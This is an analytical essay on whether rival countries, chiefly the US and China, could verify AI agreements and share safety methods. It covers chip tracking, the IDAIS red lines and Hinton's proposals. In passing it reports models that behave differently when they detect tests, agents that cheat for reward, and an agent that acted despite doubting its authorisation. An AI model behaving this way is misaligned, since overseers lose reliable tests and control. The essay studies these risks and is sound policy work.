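The United States and the Soviet Union both joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which prohibited countries from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons but set up no inspections to check compliance. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union then expanded its biological weapons programme. It hid much of the work in Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes, and the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged it in 1992.

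The Soviet biological weapons program is an awkward case for Hinton, who counts new viruses among the few dangers that rivals will cooperate to prevent. The Soviet government worked on smallpox and plague as weapons even though an epidemic could have spread back to its own people. It presumably believed it could control the germs, and governments may believe the same about their own AI.

Inspections would have been hard to design. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or germs for a weapon, as Daley notes, while a missile silo is large, fixed and easy to recognise from above. He adds that politics, including disputes over trade secrets and exports, helped defeat later attempts to introduce inspections. Large AI data centres fall between silos and fermenters. They are easy to see, but the same chips can run a permitted product, a military programme or a forbidden training run.

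### What inspectors could check

In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026), Dong Ting, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that governments should not wait for trust before they cooperate. Dong says Cold War rivals used satellites, seismometers and inspections because they distrusted each other. It is unclear whether anything in AI is as easy to observe as a missile launcher.

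The supply of advanced chips is the best candidate for monitoring. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced chips, three companies make the special memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the essential machines. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that this makes it technically possible to track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. If tracking failed, governments could halt production. The paper does not consider politics, and a halt would be an extreme step for countries whose economies depend on chips.

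Finding the chips that already exist is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had located only 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, although it looked only for large sites and used public sources. It could identify which company owned 15.7 million chips. Intelligence agencies could do better, but hundreds of thousands of chips, and perhaps millions, have no known owner.

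Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts of power, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but they may miss smaller data centres. Some people have suggested that countries could also hide data centres under the sea, but *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that nobody yet knows whether such sites could be large enough to train a leading model.

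In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) therefore prefer tracking chips to searching for secret buildings. They point out that developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites, so several small data centres could do the work of a large one. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras right away if governments let them in, while most of the other methods need years of research.

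Once inspectors know where the chips are, they still have to find out what they are doing. Baker and colleagues describe six ways to do this, three based on hardware and three on people. Chips could keep a secure record of their own work, devices could read the data passing between chips, and sensors could measure the chips' power use to check it against what the owner reports. Governments could also protect whistleblowers, interview staff and use spies. The aim is to detect unauthorised work by thousands of chips over several months without exposing a company's models or data.

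None of the hardware methods is ready to stop a determined state. Baker and colleagues expect that people could get around them until researchers make much more progress. The methods based on people are closer to ready, but nobody knows how well they would work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) presents whistleblowers as fairly promising, arguing that states would sign such an agreement only if many people were already worried about AI. The Soviet case suggests more caution, because Biopreparat had thousands of employees and about 15 years passed before a senior one reached the West and described its work.

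Better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach. Daley explains that the records needed to show a country is keeping its promise may also reveal how quickly it can assemble computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites are used for military work. A country that fears spying will hand over less, so its rival becomes more doubtful and asks for more access. AI makes this worse because it can extract more secrets from the same records. Daley wants designers to separate the evidence of compliance from other sensitive information, but he acknowledges that nobody has shown this can work against a hostile state.

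### Less computing power than outsiders assumed

Many proposals rely on a threshold for the computation used to train a model. Developers would have to declare any training run above it or get permission to start one. A 2023 American executive order set a reporting threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which seemed high at the time.

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used less computation than this, including some that set new records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). On the online forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) called the news "really bad" for agreements that depend on monitoring computation. Another user replied that Anthropic had said "most" models, so its strongest ones may have needed more.

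An H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second during training. A site with 10,000 of them, about the smallest that satellites can reliably find, would therefore complete 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a little under ten months. A site half that size could train a model with a quarter as much computation in about five months. A secret project would also need chips for experiments before the final run and for running many copies of the model afterwards, but the margin is still smaller than many designers of these agreements had assumed.

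The threshold has the same weakness as the 1972 freeze on launchers. Just as the superpowers fitted more warheads to each missile, developers can get more capability from the same amount of computation. Some of the gain comes from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Radar Digital reports that three successive Claude models predicted text almost equally well after their first stage of training, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability.

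OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based on how well a model predicts text, rather than on computation. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea but sees drawbacks, since this measure also ignores reinforcement learning. Anthropic would rather combine tests of the finished model with checks by independent evaluators inside the company. This would track the danger more closely but require far more access than counting chips.

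Falling requirements make an early start more valuable. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if governments tracked all new chips, inspectors would have to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began. Each year without tracking adds to the number they would have to find. Baker and colleagues do not expect any threshold to hold forever. They think countries can at best use verification to monitor the most advanced systems while preparing defences against what will later become cheap.

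### What they could not check

No instrument can measure what an AI will try to do. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, inspectors could tell a banned missile from a permitted one by measuring the neutrons it gave off. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) finds nothing comparable that would reveal a harmful AI before it did harm. Researchers are learning to interpret what goes on inside neural networks, but their methods are not yet good enough to convince all experts, let alone a hostile government. Testing a model's behaviour is not enough either because, as Dong notes, it may behave differently when it recognises a test.

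New ideas are also hard to monitor. A better training method can fit in a short document or in one researcher's head, and may reduce the number of chips a secret project needs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible ways to check limits on research, some meant to uncover secret projects. The length of the list suggests that work on the problem is serious, but also that no single method is likely to be enough.

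Hinton seeks cooperation on the goals of AI systems rather than their capability, and goals are harder to verify. Inspectors can check chips and large training runs, which bear on capability, but they have no reliable way to check the goals of a rival's AI. An agreement that every country will build only AI that does not seek control would therefore resemble the Biological Weapons Convention more than the 1972 limits on launchers. Sharing a method for building such AI would be easier, because the receiving country could test it for itself.

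## The proposal to share safety methods but not capabilities

Hinton wants rival countries to give each other methods for making AI benevolent while keeping their most capable models secret. In Shanghai in July 2025 he proposed an international coalition of AI safety institutes to develop such methods, according to TMTPost's *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Raises Alarm on AI Takeover Risks*. He told Jin and Qian there that each country should do its own research and share the results with everyone.

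He described the arrangement more fully to Zhao that December. Each country would have a research institute with access to its smartest AI. The institute would test techniques for making that AI not want to take over, then tell institutes abroad which techniques worked without revealing how the AI works. If a Chinese institute found that a certain kind of training stopped its best model from collecting passwords it did not need, an American institute could try the same training on an American model without seeing the Chinese one.

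Even the American institute would be hard to set up, because it would need a law or the consent of the companies that own the leading American models. It would also need many chips and a lot of help from the companies' engineers, because testing a training method means training the model again, not just querying a finished one.

### Separating goals from intelligence

The plan assumes that making an AI benevolent is largely a separate problem from making it intelligent. Hinton told Zhao that the two are "more or less independent".

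In a chess program, for example, one part looks ahead through possible moves and another scores the resulting positions. If a programmer reverses the scores, the program uses the same skill to lose. If advanced AI were built like this, a country could publish its work on scoring and keep its work on search secret.

Training a neural network adjusts the same connections whether the model is learning facts, skills or behavior, so nobody can take out the part that holds the goals and send it to Beijing. One institute could instead send another a training method. Hinton's premise is therefore that a method for instilling good goals reveals little about how to make a model intelligent, which is plausible for some methods and false for others.

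### "Maternal instincts"

Less than three weeks after his Shanghai speech, Hinton described the kind of goals he had in mind, telling a conference in Las Vegas that AI needs "maternal instincts" (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). A superintelligence with such instincts would not want to override people's orders, even though it could override any of them.

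Hinton told Zhao that evolution put a huge amount of work into making mothers care for their babies. A mother can't bear the sound of her baby crying, her hormones reward her for looking after it, and she genuinely cares about it. Developers would have to build something similar into AI on purpose. A superintelligence could then rewrite its own code to stop caring, but he thinks it would refuse, just as most mothers would refuse to switch off their feelings for their children. If one AI mother went rogue, other AI mothers would have to restrain her, because people could not.

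That last point gives a government a selfish reason to share the method. If only AI can restrain a rogue superintelligence, a country is safer when there are benevolent superintelligences in the world, including in rival countries. In its summary of Hinton's interview with Bremmer, GZERO Media similarly suggests that if either the United States or China discovered how to give AI maternal instincts, the discovery might lead to genuine cooperation.

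At a science festival in Tenerife in October 2026, Hinton sounded less sure that the protective instinct would last. He questioned whether it could endure in systems that surpass people and can change their own code, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People*, which cites the Spanish news agency EFE. This is a serious doubt about the proposal, because a method that works on one model is of limited use if the model's successors can discard it.

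The comparison with mothers describes the desired result but does not explain how to train for it. A neural network has no hormones, and researchers would need some way to tell real care from a good imitation. According to 观察者网, Hinton said on *Firing Line* that he thinks people could train AI to care about them, but that they don't understand enough about how. With so little research under way, a coalition of institutes formed now would first have to find a method to share. The institutes could still share their failures, which would save the others time.

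Governments might also disagree about what they want the AI to care about. Hinton told Zhao that the usual talk of aligning AI with human values confuses him, because people's values conflict. He compared aligning AI with them to drawing a line parallel to two lines at right angles. Rival governments could probably agree that AI should not want to take over, which is a narrower aim than having it care about people. He also told Zhao that AI makes it easy for a government to suppress dissent, in the United States as well as in China. A motherly AI might refuse to help with that, so some officials would prefer a method that produced obedience.

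### Why sharing costs less than slowing down

A country that shares a safety method keeps its chips, researchers and models, so it does not fall behind other countries as it would if it slowed its AI research. If the method lowers the risk of AI takeover everywhere without changing the countries' relative power, the country loses nothing by sharing it. Hinton told Jin and Qian that any country that found a good method would be "very happy to share it".

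A country that shares a safety method also gains even if its rival gives nothing back. A rival that ignored the method would be no more dangerous than before, so the country would not need inspectors to check whether the rival was using it. This avoids much of the verification problem that makes other agreements difficult.

Sharing a safety method can be worthwhile even if it helps the rival a little. In the earlier game, each government loses 10 points if an AI takes over, so a method that cut the risk of takeover by a rival's AI by 5 percentage points would be worth half a point to the government that shared it. That government would benefit from sharing as long as it lost less than half a point from the rival becoming stronger. If a takeover meant losing 100 points, it could accept a loss of up to 5.

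However, a method that only partly worked could backfire. In the same game, a shared method that lowered the risk from 30% to 10% might lead two governments that had been holding back to start racing, which would raise the chance of a takeover from zero to 10%. This is less of a worry if both countries are already racing, because the method would make the race safer.

### When a safety method strengthens a rival

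Filtering training data is a fairly safe method to share. Hinton complained to Zhao that developers train language models on everything they can get, which probably includes the diaries of serial killers. He would not teach a child to read from those, and he wants developers to choose their data more carefully, though he doesn't think this would solve the whole problem. Suppose an institute found that removing a certain kind of text, such as stories that portray successful deceivers favorably, made its model less inclined to deceive people. It could describe that text in a few pages and reveal almost nothing about its model's design. Using the filter would hardly make a rival's AI smarter, because it would only remove a little of the rival's data.

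Even filters can be sensitive, because one that removes instructions for making weapons reveals what a government considers dangerous, and a hostile reader might find that useful.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) shows how sharing a safety method can hurt the country that shares it. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and further training rewards the first model for answers that score well. Paul Christiano, who led alignment work at OpenAI, invented RLHF, according to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). It was a way to get models to do what people want, but this also makes them much better products, and RLHF became a main ingredient of ChatGPT. Researchers published the idea, and developers in both countries now use versions of it. A government that had kept the details secret would have given its own companies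 a head start.

Much of the work Hinton hopes for might be more like RLHF than like the filter. A model fixated on reward may cheat on a task, as OpenAI's agents did, so customers can't rely on it. A method that stopped the cheating would reduce the danger of takeover but also make the model more useful to a bank or an army. The country sharing it would have to judge whether the added safety was worth the help to its rival, and the two governments might well disagree.

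Sharing safety research can also free the recipient's researchers for other work. If Chinese institutes solved a problem that American companies would otherwise have had to solve, those companies could move people to making their models smarter, even if the solution revealed nothing about how to do so.

### What the tests give away

Hinton wants the institutes to test methods on the smartest AI in each country because a result from a weak model may not apply to a strong one. But an institute that wants others to believe its result has to describe the model it used. Reporting that a training method worked on a model that can break into a well-defended network on its own is far more convincing than reporting only that the method worked, but it also reveals a capability that a rival would want to know about.

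The institute could describe the method and leave out the evidence. Institutes abroad would then have to repeat the experiment on their own models, which they ought to do anyway. This would protect the secret, but it would slow everybody down and waste effort on methods the sender might have known were weak.

A safety method might also fail on a foreign model. The leading American and Chinese models are mostly similar neural networks, so a broad idea has a decent chance of transferring, but the details may not. Safety training that works on one company's model could fail on another's because the earlier stages of training were different, and the sender could not help find the fault without learning how the receiver's model was made.

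If a flawed method did transfer, countries could all make the same mistake. A training technique might teach models to behave well only when they recognise a test, and every institute might then report a success. Independent tests on different models would reduce this danger only if the institutes also used different tests.

### The locks on nuclear weapons

In the early 1960s, the United States shared a nuclear safety method, the basic design of the permissive action link, with the Soviet Union, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025). A permissive action link is a coded lock inside a nuclear weapon that prevents anyone without the code from arming it. President Kennedy had ordered these locks in 1962 for American weapons stationed with NATO allies, because a rogue officer or an allied government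 might otherwise have been able to use a weapon without permission.

This example fits Hinton's proposal closely. An unauthorised Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans, so the United States gained from better Soviet locks. The lock didn't make a Soviet warhead more powerful, and Bucknall and colleagues note that early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about weapons. The Soviet Union didn't have to give anything in return.

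The proposal draws on *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), a study by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding of how countries share nuclear safety technology. Ding argues that the difficulty of sharing depends on how complicated the technology is. One country can share a simple device with another by describing it. Sharing a complicated one also requires hands-on help from people who know it, which takes trust between specialists and may reveal much more than a description would.

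Later cases were less encouraging. By the 1990s the locks were more sophisticated and were built more deeply into the weapons. The Clinton administration declined to share the technology with China, partly because it might have taught the Chinese too much about American warheads. After 2001 American officials considered offering it to Pakistan but had a similar worry. Pakistani officials suspected that an American lock might contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons.

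So the precedent supports sharing a method that is simple and easy to separate from the weapon. If AI researchers discover that one change to the training data prevents takeover, the United States could probably tell China as easily as it told the Soviet Union about the locks. If the method depends on many details of how a company trains its models, explaining it would give away much of the model. A Chinese institute might also suspect a hidden flaw in American code, as the Pakistanis did with the locks, although it would have less to fear from a written method that its own engineers could rebuild.

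The comparison is also limited, whatever the method, because the Kennedy administration had a lock that worked, and the weapon it secured could not try to defeat it. Hinton's institutes would be trying to restrain an AI that could become smarter than the people who designed the restraint.

### Which safety research rivals could share

Bucknall and colleagues looked at the problem one kind of research at a time. The group includes researchers from Oxford, RAND and other Western institutions, as well as Yoshua Bengio. They asked whether cooperation might:

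- advance dangerous AI capabilities worldwide
- help a rival's capabilities more than one's own
- expose sensitive information, including secrets that have nothing to do with AI
- give a rival an opportunity to do harm, such as by hiding a flaw in shared software

They applied these criteria to four areas, and judged the first two in the table easier for rivals to share than the others.

| Area | What rivals might share | A main danger | Judgement |
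|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Ways to check how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors could learn about a site's hardware and security | Easier |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident, or standards for protecting models from theft | Governments could push standards that favour their own companies | Easier |
| Infrastructure | Software and computers for safety research | A rival could use them to build more capable AI | Harder |
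| Evaluations | Tests of what a model can do | The tests may show a rival how to get more out of its own models | Harder |

Sharing evaluation methods can also help a rival improve its models. To find out how dangerous a model could be, testers have to get its best performance out of it, and the techniques they use can also make the model more capable. For example, researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" improved its results on many tasks, and some developers then built this instruction into their products. Bucknall and colleagues therefore think rivals could work together more safely on less sensitive tests, such as whether a model produces false or biased content. They don't think countries should avoid more sensitive areas altogether, and note that the American and British safety institutes have already tested a model together, though those countries are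 close allies.

This ranking gives Hinton's case only limited support. Bucknall and colleagues did not rate research on training AI to have good goals, the work he most wants countries to share. By their criteria it would probably rank somewhere in the middle. Publishing an idea gives a rival little opportunity for sabotage and need not expose a secret, but they cite RLHF as an example of safety research that also improves performance. The testing Hinton wants on each country's best AI also falls largely under evaluations, one of the areas they consider harder to cooperate on. His design avoids some of the danger by having each country run its own tests at home.

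Scientists in the two countries can share ordinary research without a new institute. Bucknall and colleagues report that Chinese researchers have been the Americans' most frequent foreign co-authors on AI safety since 2017, though Americans write most of their safety papers without one. The institutes would add evidence from models that neither country publishes.

Sharing safety research also has support among people who work for competing companies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei. It says that agreeing on research priorities and sharing much of what people learn often has "little to no competitive cost", and compares this to Boeing and Airbus working together on aviation safety. The contributors spoke for themselves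 rather than for their employers or governments, so their support shows that experts find the idea reasonable but doesn't commit any company or government to it.

The comparison with aircraft makers somewhat understates the risk of sharing, because Boeing can't use an Airbus safety report to gain a military advantage over Airbus. Casper and Mindermann also write that doubts about the reliability and security of AI agents are holding back their use, so progress on safety would help innovation. This gives companies a good reason to invest in safety, but it also means that a country that shares its progress may help its rival deploy AI agents faster.

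### Whether there is a method worth sharing

The strongest reason for doubt in 2026 is that researchers do not know whether today's alignment training would still work in a superintelligence. According to Patel, Christiano, who now heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. He expects removing opportunities to cheat and building better graders to help for the next few generations of models. This is one expert's judgement, and a combination of approaches might do better than any one alone, but Christiano invented one of the most successful methods so far.

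Tests of current models are also becoming harder to interpret. Casper and Mindermann report that some models have begun to detect when they are being tested, and that behaviour undermining human control is now a major practical challenge for safety testing. Developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, so people may also struggle to check the AI doing the overseeing.

In the Hugging Face attack, at least one agent went ahead despite doubts about whether it was authorised, which suggests that knowing a rule is not enough to make an AI follow it. The attack shows why an institute would need to test a safety method on long, unfamiliar tasks as well as on questions about what an AI ought to do. It doesn't show that OpenAI's usual training fails, because the safeguards had been weakened.

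Patel reports that Christiano hopes AI systems will find the solution themselves during an intelligence explosion, a period when AI rapidly improves AI. Sharing the solution then would be difficult, because the discovery would probably happen inside the leading company when its lead was growing fastest and its secrets were most valuable, and the method might depend on how its newest models worked. The other country could need the method within weeks. Institutes that had already agreed on what to share and how to send it would be much more likely to share it in time than governments that started negotiating then.

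Methods that work only on the next few generations of AI models could still be worth sharing, because safer models would give people more time and better tools for finding a lasting solution. But governments can't count on finding one before superintelligence arrives. The global containment body that Hinton now also wants could in principle reduce the danger without a proven method. But it would have to restrict what countries build, and avoiding such restrictions is the main advantage of sharing methods alone.

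### A joint laboratory instead

Goldstein and Salib propose that the United States and China share capabilities as well as safety methods. They point out that an AI model is computer code, which the leading country could copy for its rival at almost no cost. If both countries had the best model, neither would gain a decisive advantage from it, and the race would lose its purpose. Neither government could trust a promise to share, since the other could hand over an inferior model and secretly keep a better one. Goldstein and Salib therefore want the two governments to set up a joint laboratory and make it the best in the world.

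The laboratory, which Goldstein and Salib suggest calling OpenSeek, would begin as a merger of two leading companies, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. It would hire the best researchers from both countries, and both governments would channel their AI investment into it. It would train one basic model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version, each suited to that country's politics and values. The two countries would also split the computing power for running the models roughly equally, because even a superb model is not much use to a country that can run only a few copies.

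Two countries that share safety methods through Hinton's institutes could still race each other, and each may skip precautions to stay ahead. Goldstein and Salib argue that a joint laboratory, if it worked, would remove that pressure and could take the time to monitor its systems for safety.

It would also require much more from both governments. They write that peace on AI requires only "giving up a shot at ruling the world", but this understates what their proposal involves. The United States would give up a lead that it protects with export controls. Each government would also have to believe that the other was not running a better project in secret, perhaps with people trained at the joint laboratory. Their answer is to keep the laboratory ahead of everyone else, but that means gathering the world's best researchers and the largest stock of chips in one place and moving as fast as any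 secret competitor might. The laboratory could then reach superintelligence before anyone knew how to make it safe.

Separate versions of the joint model are another weak point, because a government that adapted the model to its own values might weaken the shared safety training, on purpose or by accident. Developers can remove a model's safeguards by retraining it, which Casper and Mindermann describe as relatively easy for models that anyone can download. The two governments would therefore need to share methods for keeping the safety training intact, much as Hinton suggests.

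A smaller version might suit both proposals. Bucknall and colleagues discuss a shared computing cluster for safety research, which would let scientists run experiments too large for a university. The cluster would not need to hold either country's best model. A participant could still misuse the chips to build more capable AI, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest using the cluster to test ways of checking what the chips are doing.

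## The consensus statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety

Hinton has signed three joint statements with Chinese scientists that ask governments for the kind of cooperation he predicts. All three came out of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of five meetings held between October 2023 and April 2026. Four computer scientists started the series: Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Yao, like Bengio and Hinton, has won the Turing Award, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu.

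The Safe AI Forum, a small nonprofit, runs the meetings. Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk founded it as a project of FAR.AI, an AI safety group, and it has since become independent, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). The forum takes no money from corporate AI labs, according to FAR.AI's page *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. This removes one source of bias, but most people who come to a meeting about catastrophic risk already take the risk seriously, so their consensus is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believe.

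### How a statement is made

At each meeting the experts discuss technical and political questions, agree on a text and sign it in their own names. They then usually present it to people with more power. In Beijing in March 2024 they met senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of 01.AI. The officials "expressed enthusiasm" for the statement, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), but this is the organisers' own description and mentions no promises. In Venice the audience included Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and in Shanghai the experts again met senior Chinese officials and executives.

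The organisers mention no similar meeting with senior American officials. This gap matters because Hinton's argument depends on both governments understanding the danger.

IDAIS is an unofficial dialogue, so a signature from a Chinese professor or an Anthropic researcher commits only that person, not their government or employer. Some dialogues do not commit even individual participants. For example, the recommendations of an INHR/CNAS working group on AI and biotechnology come with a warning that they do not necessarily reflect the views of all participants.

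Unofficial talks can still give governments a text that experts on both sides accept, and keep people in contact when official talks have stopped. In *From Geneva* (Hass and Edelman 2026), R. David Edelman draws on seven years in another such dialogue to argue for continuing to talk despite the competition. Unofficial talks can also identify subjects where agreement is easier. American and Chinese experts who met in Beijing in November 2025 later called for more cooperation to stop non-state groups misusing biology, according to NTI, the American nonprofit that co-organised the meeting with a Chinese arms control association. IDAIS took up the same subject in April 2026.

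### The five red lines

The first dialogue took place at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, on 18–20 October 2023, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). The participants published their statement on 31 October, the day before the British government's AI Safety Summit. They asked for "clear red lines" that would require any AI system crossing them to be shut down immediately, along with all its copies, but did not say what the lines should be. CHAI, Russell's research centre, published the text in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023).

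The second statement, from Beijing, proposed five lines. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) they are roughly as follows:

- **Autonomous replication or improvement:** no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself, or create others as capable, without explicit human approval and assistance.
- **Power seeking:** no system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
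- **Weapons:** no system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction.
- **Cyberattacks:** no system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- **Deception:** no system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross the other lines.

The Beijing statement also drew a comparison to the Cold War, as Hinton often does, and credited scientists and governments together with having "helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe." To enforce the lines, it asked governments to register the most powerful models and large training runs. Countries whose rules failed an international audit would lose access to global markets. That threat might work well against a small country but would be much harder to use against the United States or China, which have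 the largest markets and most of the leading developers.

Four of the five lines limit what an AI is able to do or what it enables people to do. Only the line on power seeking is purely about its behaviour. This is somewhat at odds with Hinton's later argument that countries will cooperate on what AI wants but not on how capable it is. He signed a statement that called for governments to ban AI that can carry out cyberattacks by itself, but later ruled out cooperation on cyberattacks. He could reply that scientists should ask for more than they expect to get.

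The terms "unduly", "substantially" and "serious" are also open to much dispute. Dong accepts that deciding where to place red lines will remain partly political, however good the tests become.

Both early statements asked AI developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety. Hinton had asked for about half in May 2023.

### Venice and Shanghai

The Venice statement of September 2024 came closest to Hinton's own proposal. It asked states to "carve out AI safety as a cooperative area", separate from their competition over capabilities. It also called AI safety a "global public good", a phrase the 2023 statement had already used. A public good benefits everyone, including those who did not pay for it. The label is accurate and gives reason for hope, but it also describes a problem, since countries are often tempted to let others pay for public goods.

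IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) contains three proposals. National safety authorities would agree on how to report incidents and respond to emergencies, with an international body to bring them together. Developers would have to prove that their most capable models were safe. Governments and philanthropists would pay for independent research on safety and on methods that could eventually let states verify each other's claims.

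The second proposal is the most demanding. Once a model passed an early-warning threshold, a sign that it might be close to a red line, its developer would need a safety case, a quantitative argument that would convince the scientific community that the design was safe. Engineers in other dangerous industries already have to produce safety cases. The Venice signatories said that states could require independent experts to approve the case before any further training. But nobody knows how to make such a case for a superintelligence. If governments applied the rule strictly, development would stop at the threshold until somebody found out how. Hinton's plan to share safety methods was meant to avoid such restrictions.

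The Shanghai meeting of July 2025 produced a more urgent text. Earlier statements had mostly described AI escaping control as a future danger, but this one says that some systems already show the "capability and propensity" to undermine their makers' attempts to control them, and gives several examples. The *Special Edition* newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, describes this as the main change and notes that much of the rest repeats earlier statements.

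The signatories asked for safety checks by developers before and after release, red lines that outsiders can verify, and research on systems that are safe by design. The red lines were now meant to cover actions that an AI must never take. Such limits fit Hinton's focus on goals better than limits on capability would, and they require less of governments, because a country could keep a powerful AI as long as it behaved. But they are harder to verify, since a model may behave well only when it detects a test.

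### London

The fifth dialogue met at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026 and dealt mainly with people misusing AI. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026; the title refers to preventing large-scale harm from AI-driven attacks) gives the statement in English and Chinese. The statement predicts that within a year, criminals, terrorists and even individuals with very few resources will gain some cyberattack abilities that only states used to have. It describes biological misuse as "not far behind". It mentions loss of control only near the end, as one of the broader future risks.

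The signatories wanted governments and developers to agree on levels of hacking ability that would trigger testing and a delayed release. They asked for a legal compact because voluntary promises alone were not enough. People who defend computer systems would get early access to a dangerous model so they could repair weaknesses first. Companies that make synthetic DNA would have to screen their customers' orders. The statement puts particular responsibility for coordination on the United States and China.

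Anthropic's decision to restrict access to its Claude Mythos Preview model explains the meeting's timing. The company had done so ten days earlier because the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws, as *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) recounts.

The London statement suggests that Hinton was too quick to dismiss cooperation on cyberattacks. Two governments that spy on each other may still both want to keep AI tools for cyberattacks away from criminals, just as the nuclear powers wanted to keep the bomb from everyone else. This is easier to agree on than the Beijing statement's red line because both governments could keep their own tools, but for the same reason it would do less to prevent a takeover by an American or Chinese system. Better testing before release would help against both criminal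 misuse and takeover.

### Who signed

Yao, Bengio, Russell and Zhang signed all five statements. The table shows the other signatories who matter most to Hinton's argument, taken from the lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

| Statement | Hinton | Fu Ying | Dan Hendrycks | Staff of AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | No | No | No | None |
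| Beijing, March 2024 | Yes | Yes | No | Zhipu AI, ByteDance, RealAI |
| Venice, September 2024 | Yes | Yes | No | Zhipu AI, Anthropic |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Anthropic, StepFun, RealAI |

Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names the four founders among the signatories but does not mention Hinton. The other Tsinghua report does not mention him either, so there is no good reason to add the London Declaration to Hinton's list.

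Hinton signed the Beijing statement, but sources disagree about whether he was in Beijing in 2024. The organisers list him as an attendee, whereas Concordia AI says that his trip to Shanghai in July 2025 appears to have been his first visit to China. Concordia AI was well placed to know, since its head took part in the Shanghai dialogue. Hinton most likely signed the Beijing statement without travelling, and perhaps joined by video. Gelonghui's *WAIC 2025* reports that he had not travelled for a long time because of back pain. He also signed the Venice statement, though the organisers do not name him among the scientists who gathered there.

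Fu Ying is a former vice foreign minister of China. The signatories in Shanghai included two staff members of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, and researchers from the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. People in these positions would probably not sign a text that the Chinese government strongly opposed. Their signatures are fair evidence that Chinese experts can discuss loss of control openly, and weaker evidence that the country's leaders are worried about it.

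Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco and was also advising Elon Musk's company xAI when he signed. He helped write the proposal for deterring rivals by threatening to sabotage their AI projects, so his signature shows that a person can favour international red lines without expecting rivals to trust each other. No one from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or DeepSeek appears on the lists from 2023 to 2025, although any agreement on the most powerful systems would have to include those companies.

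### Effects on governments and companies

In May 2024, two months after the Beijing meeting, 27 governments and the European Union agreed in Seoul to develop shared thresholds for unacceptable AI risks, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. The United States joined the agreement, but China did not. Concordia AI cited the five red lines in its contribution to the summit.

The closest match to the statements is a framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory published with Concordia AI in July 2025. It sets red lines and earlier warning signs for dangers including hacking, biological and chemical weapons, deception, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research. A technical report then tested 18 models against them. The laboratory had co-hosted that month's dialogue, and two of its researchers had signed the Venice statement, so the statements may well have influenced the framework.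 But the framework also resembles those of Western companies, which could also explain the match.

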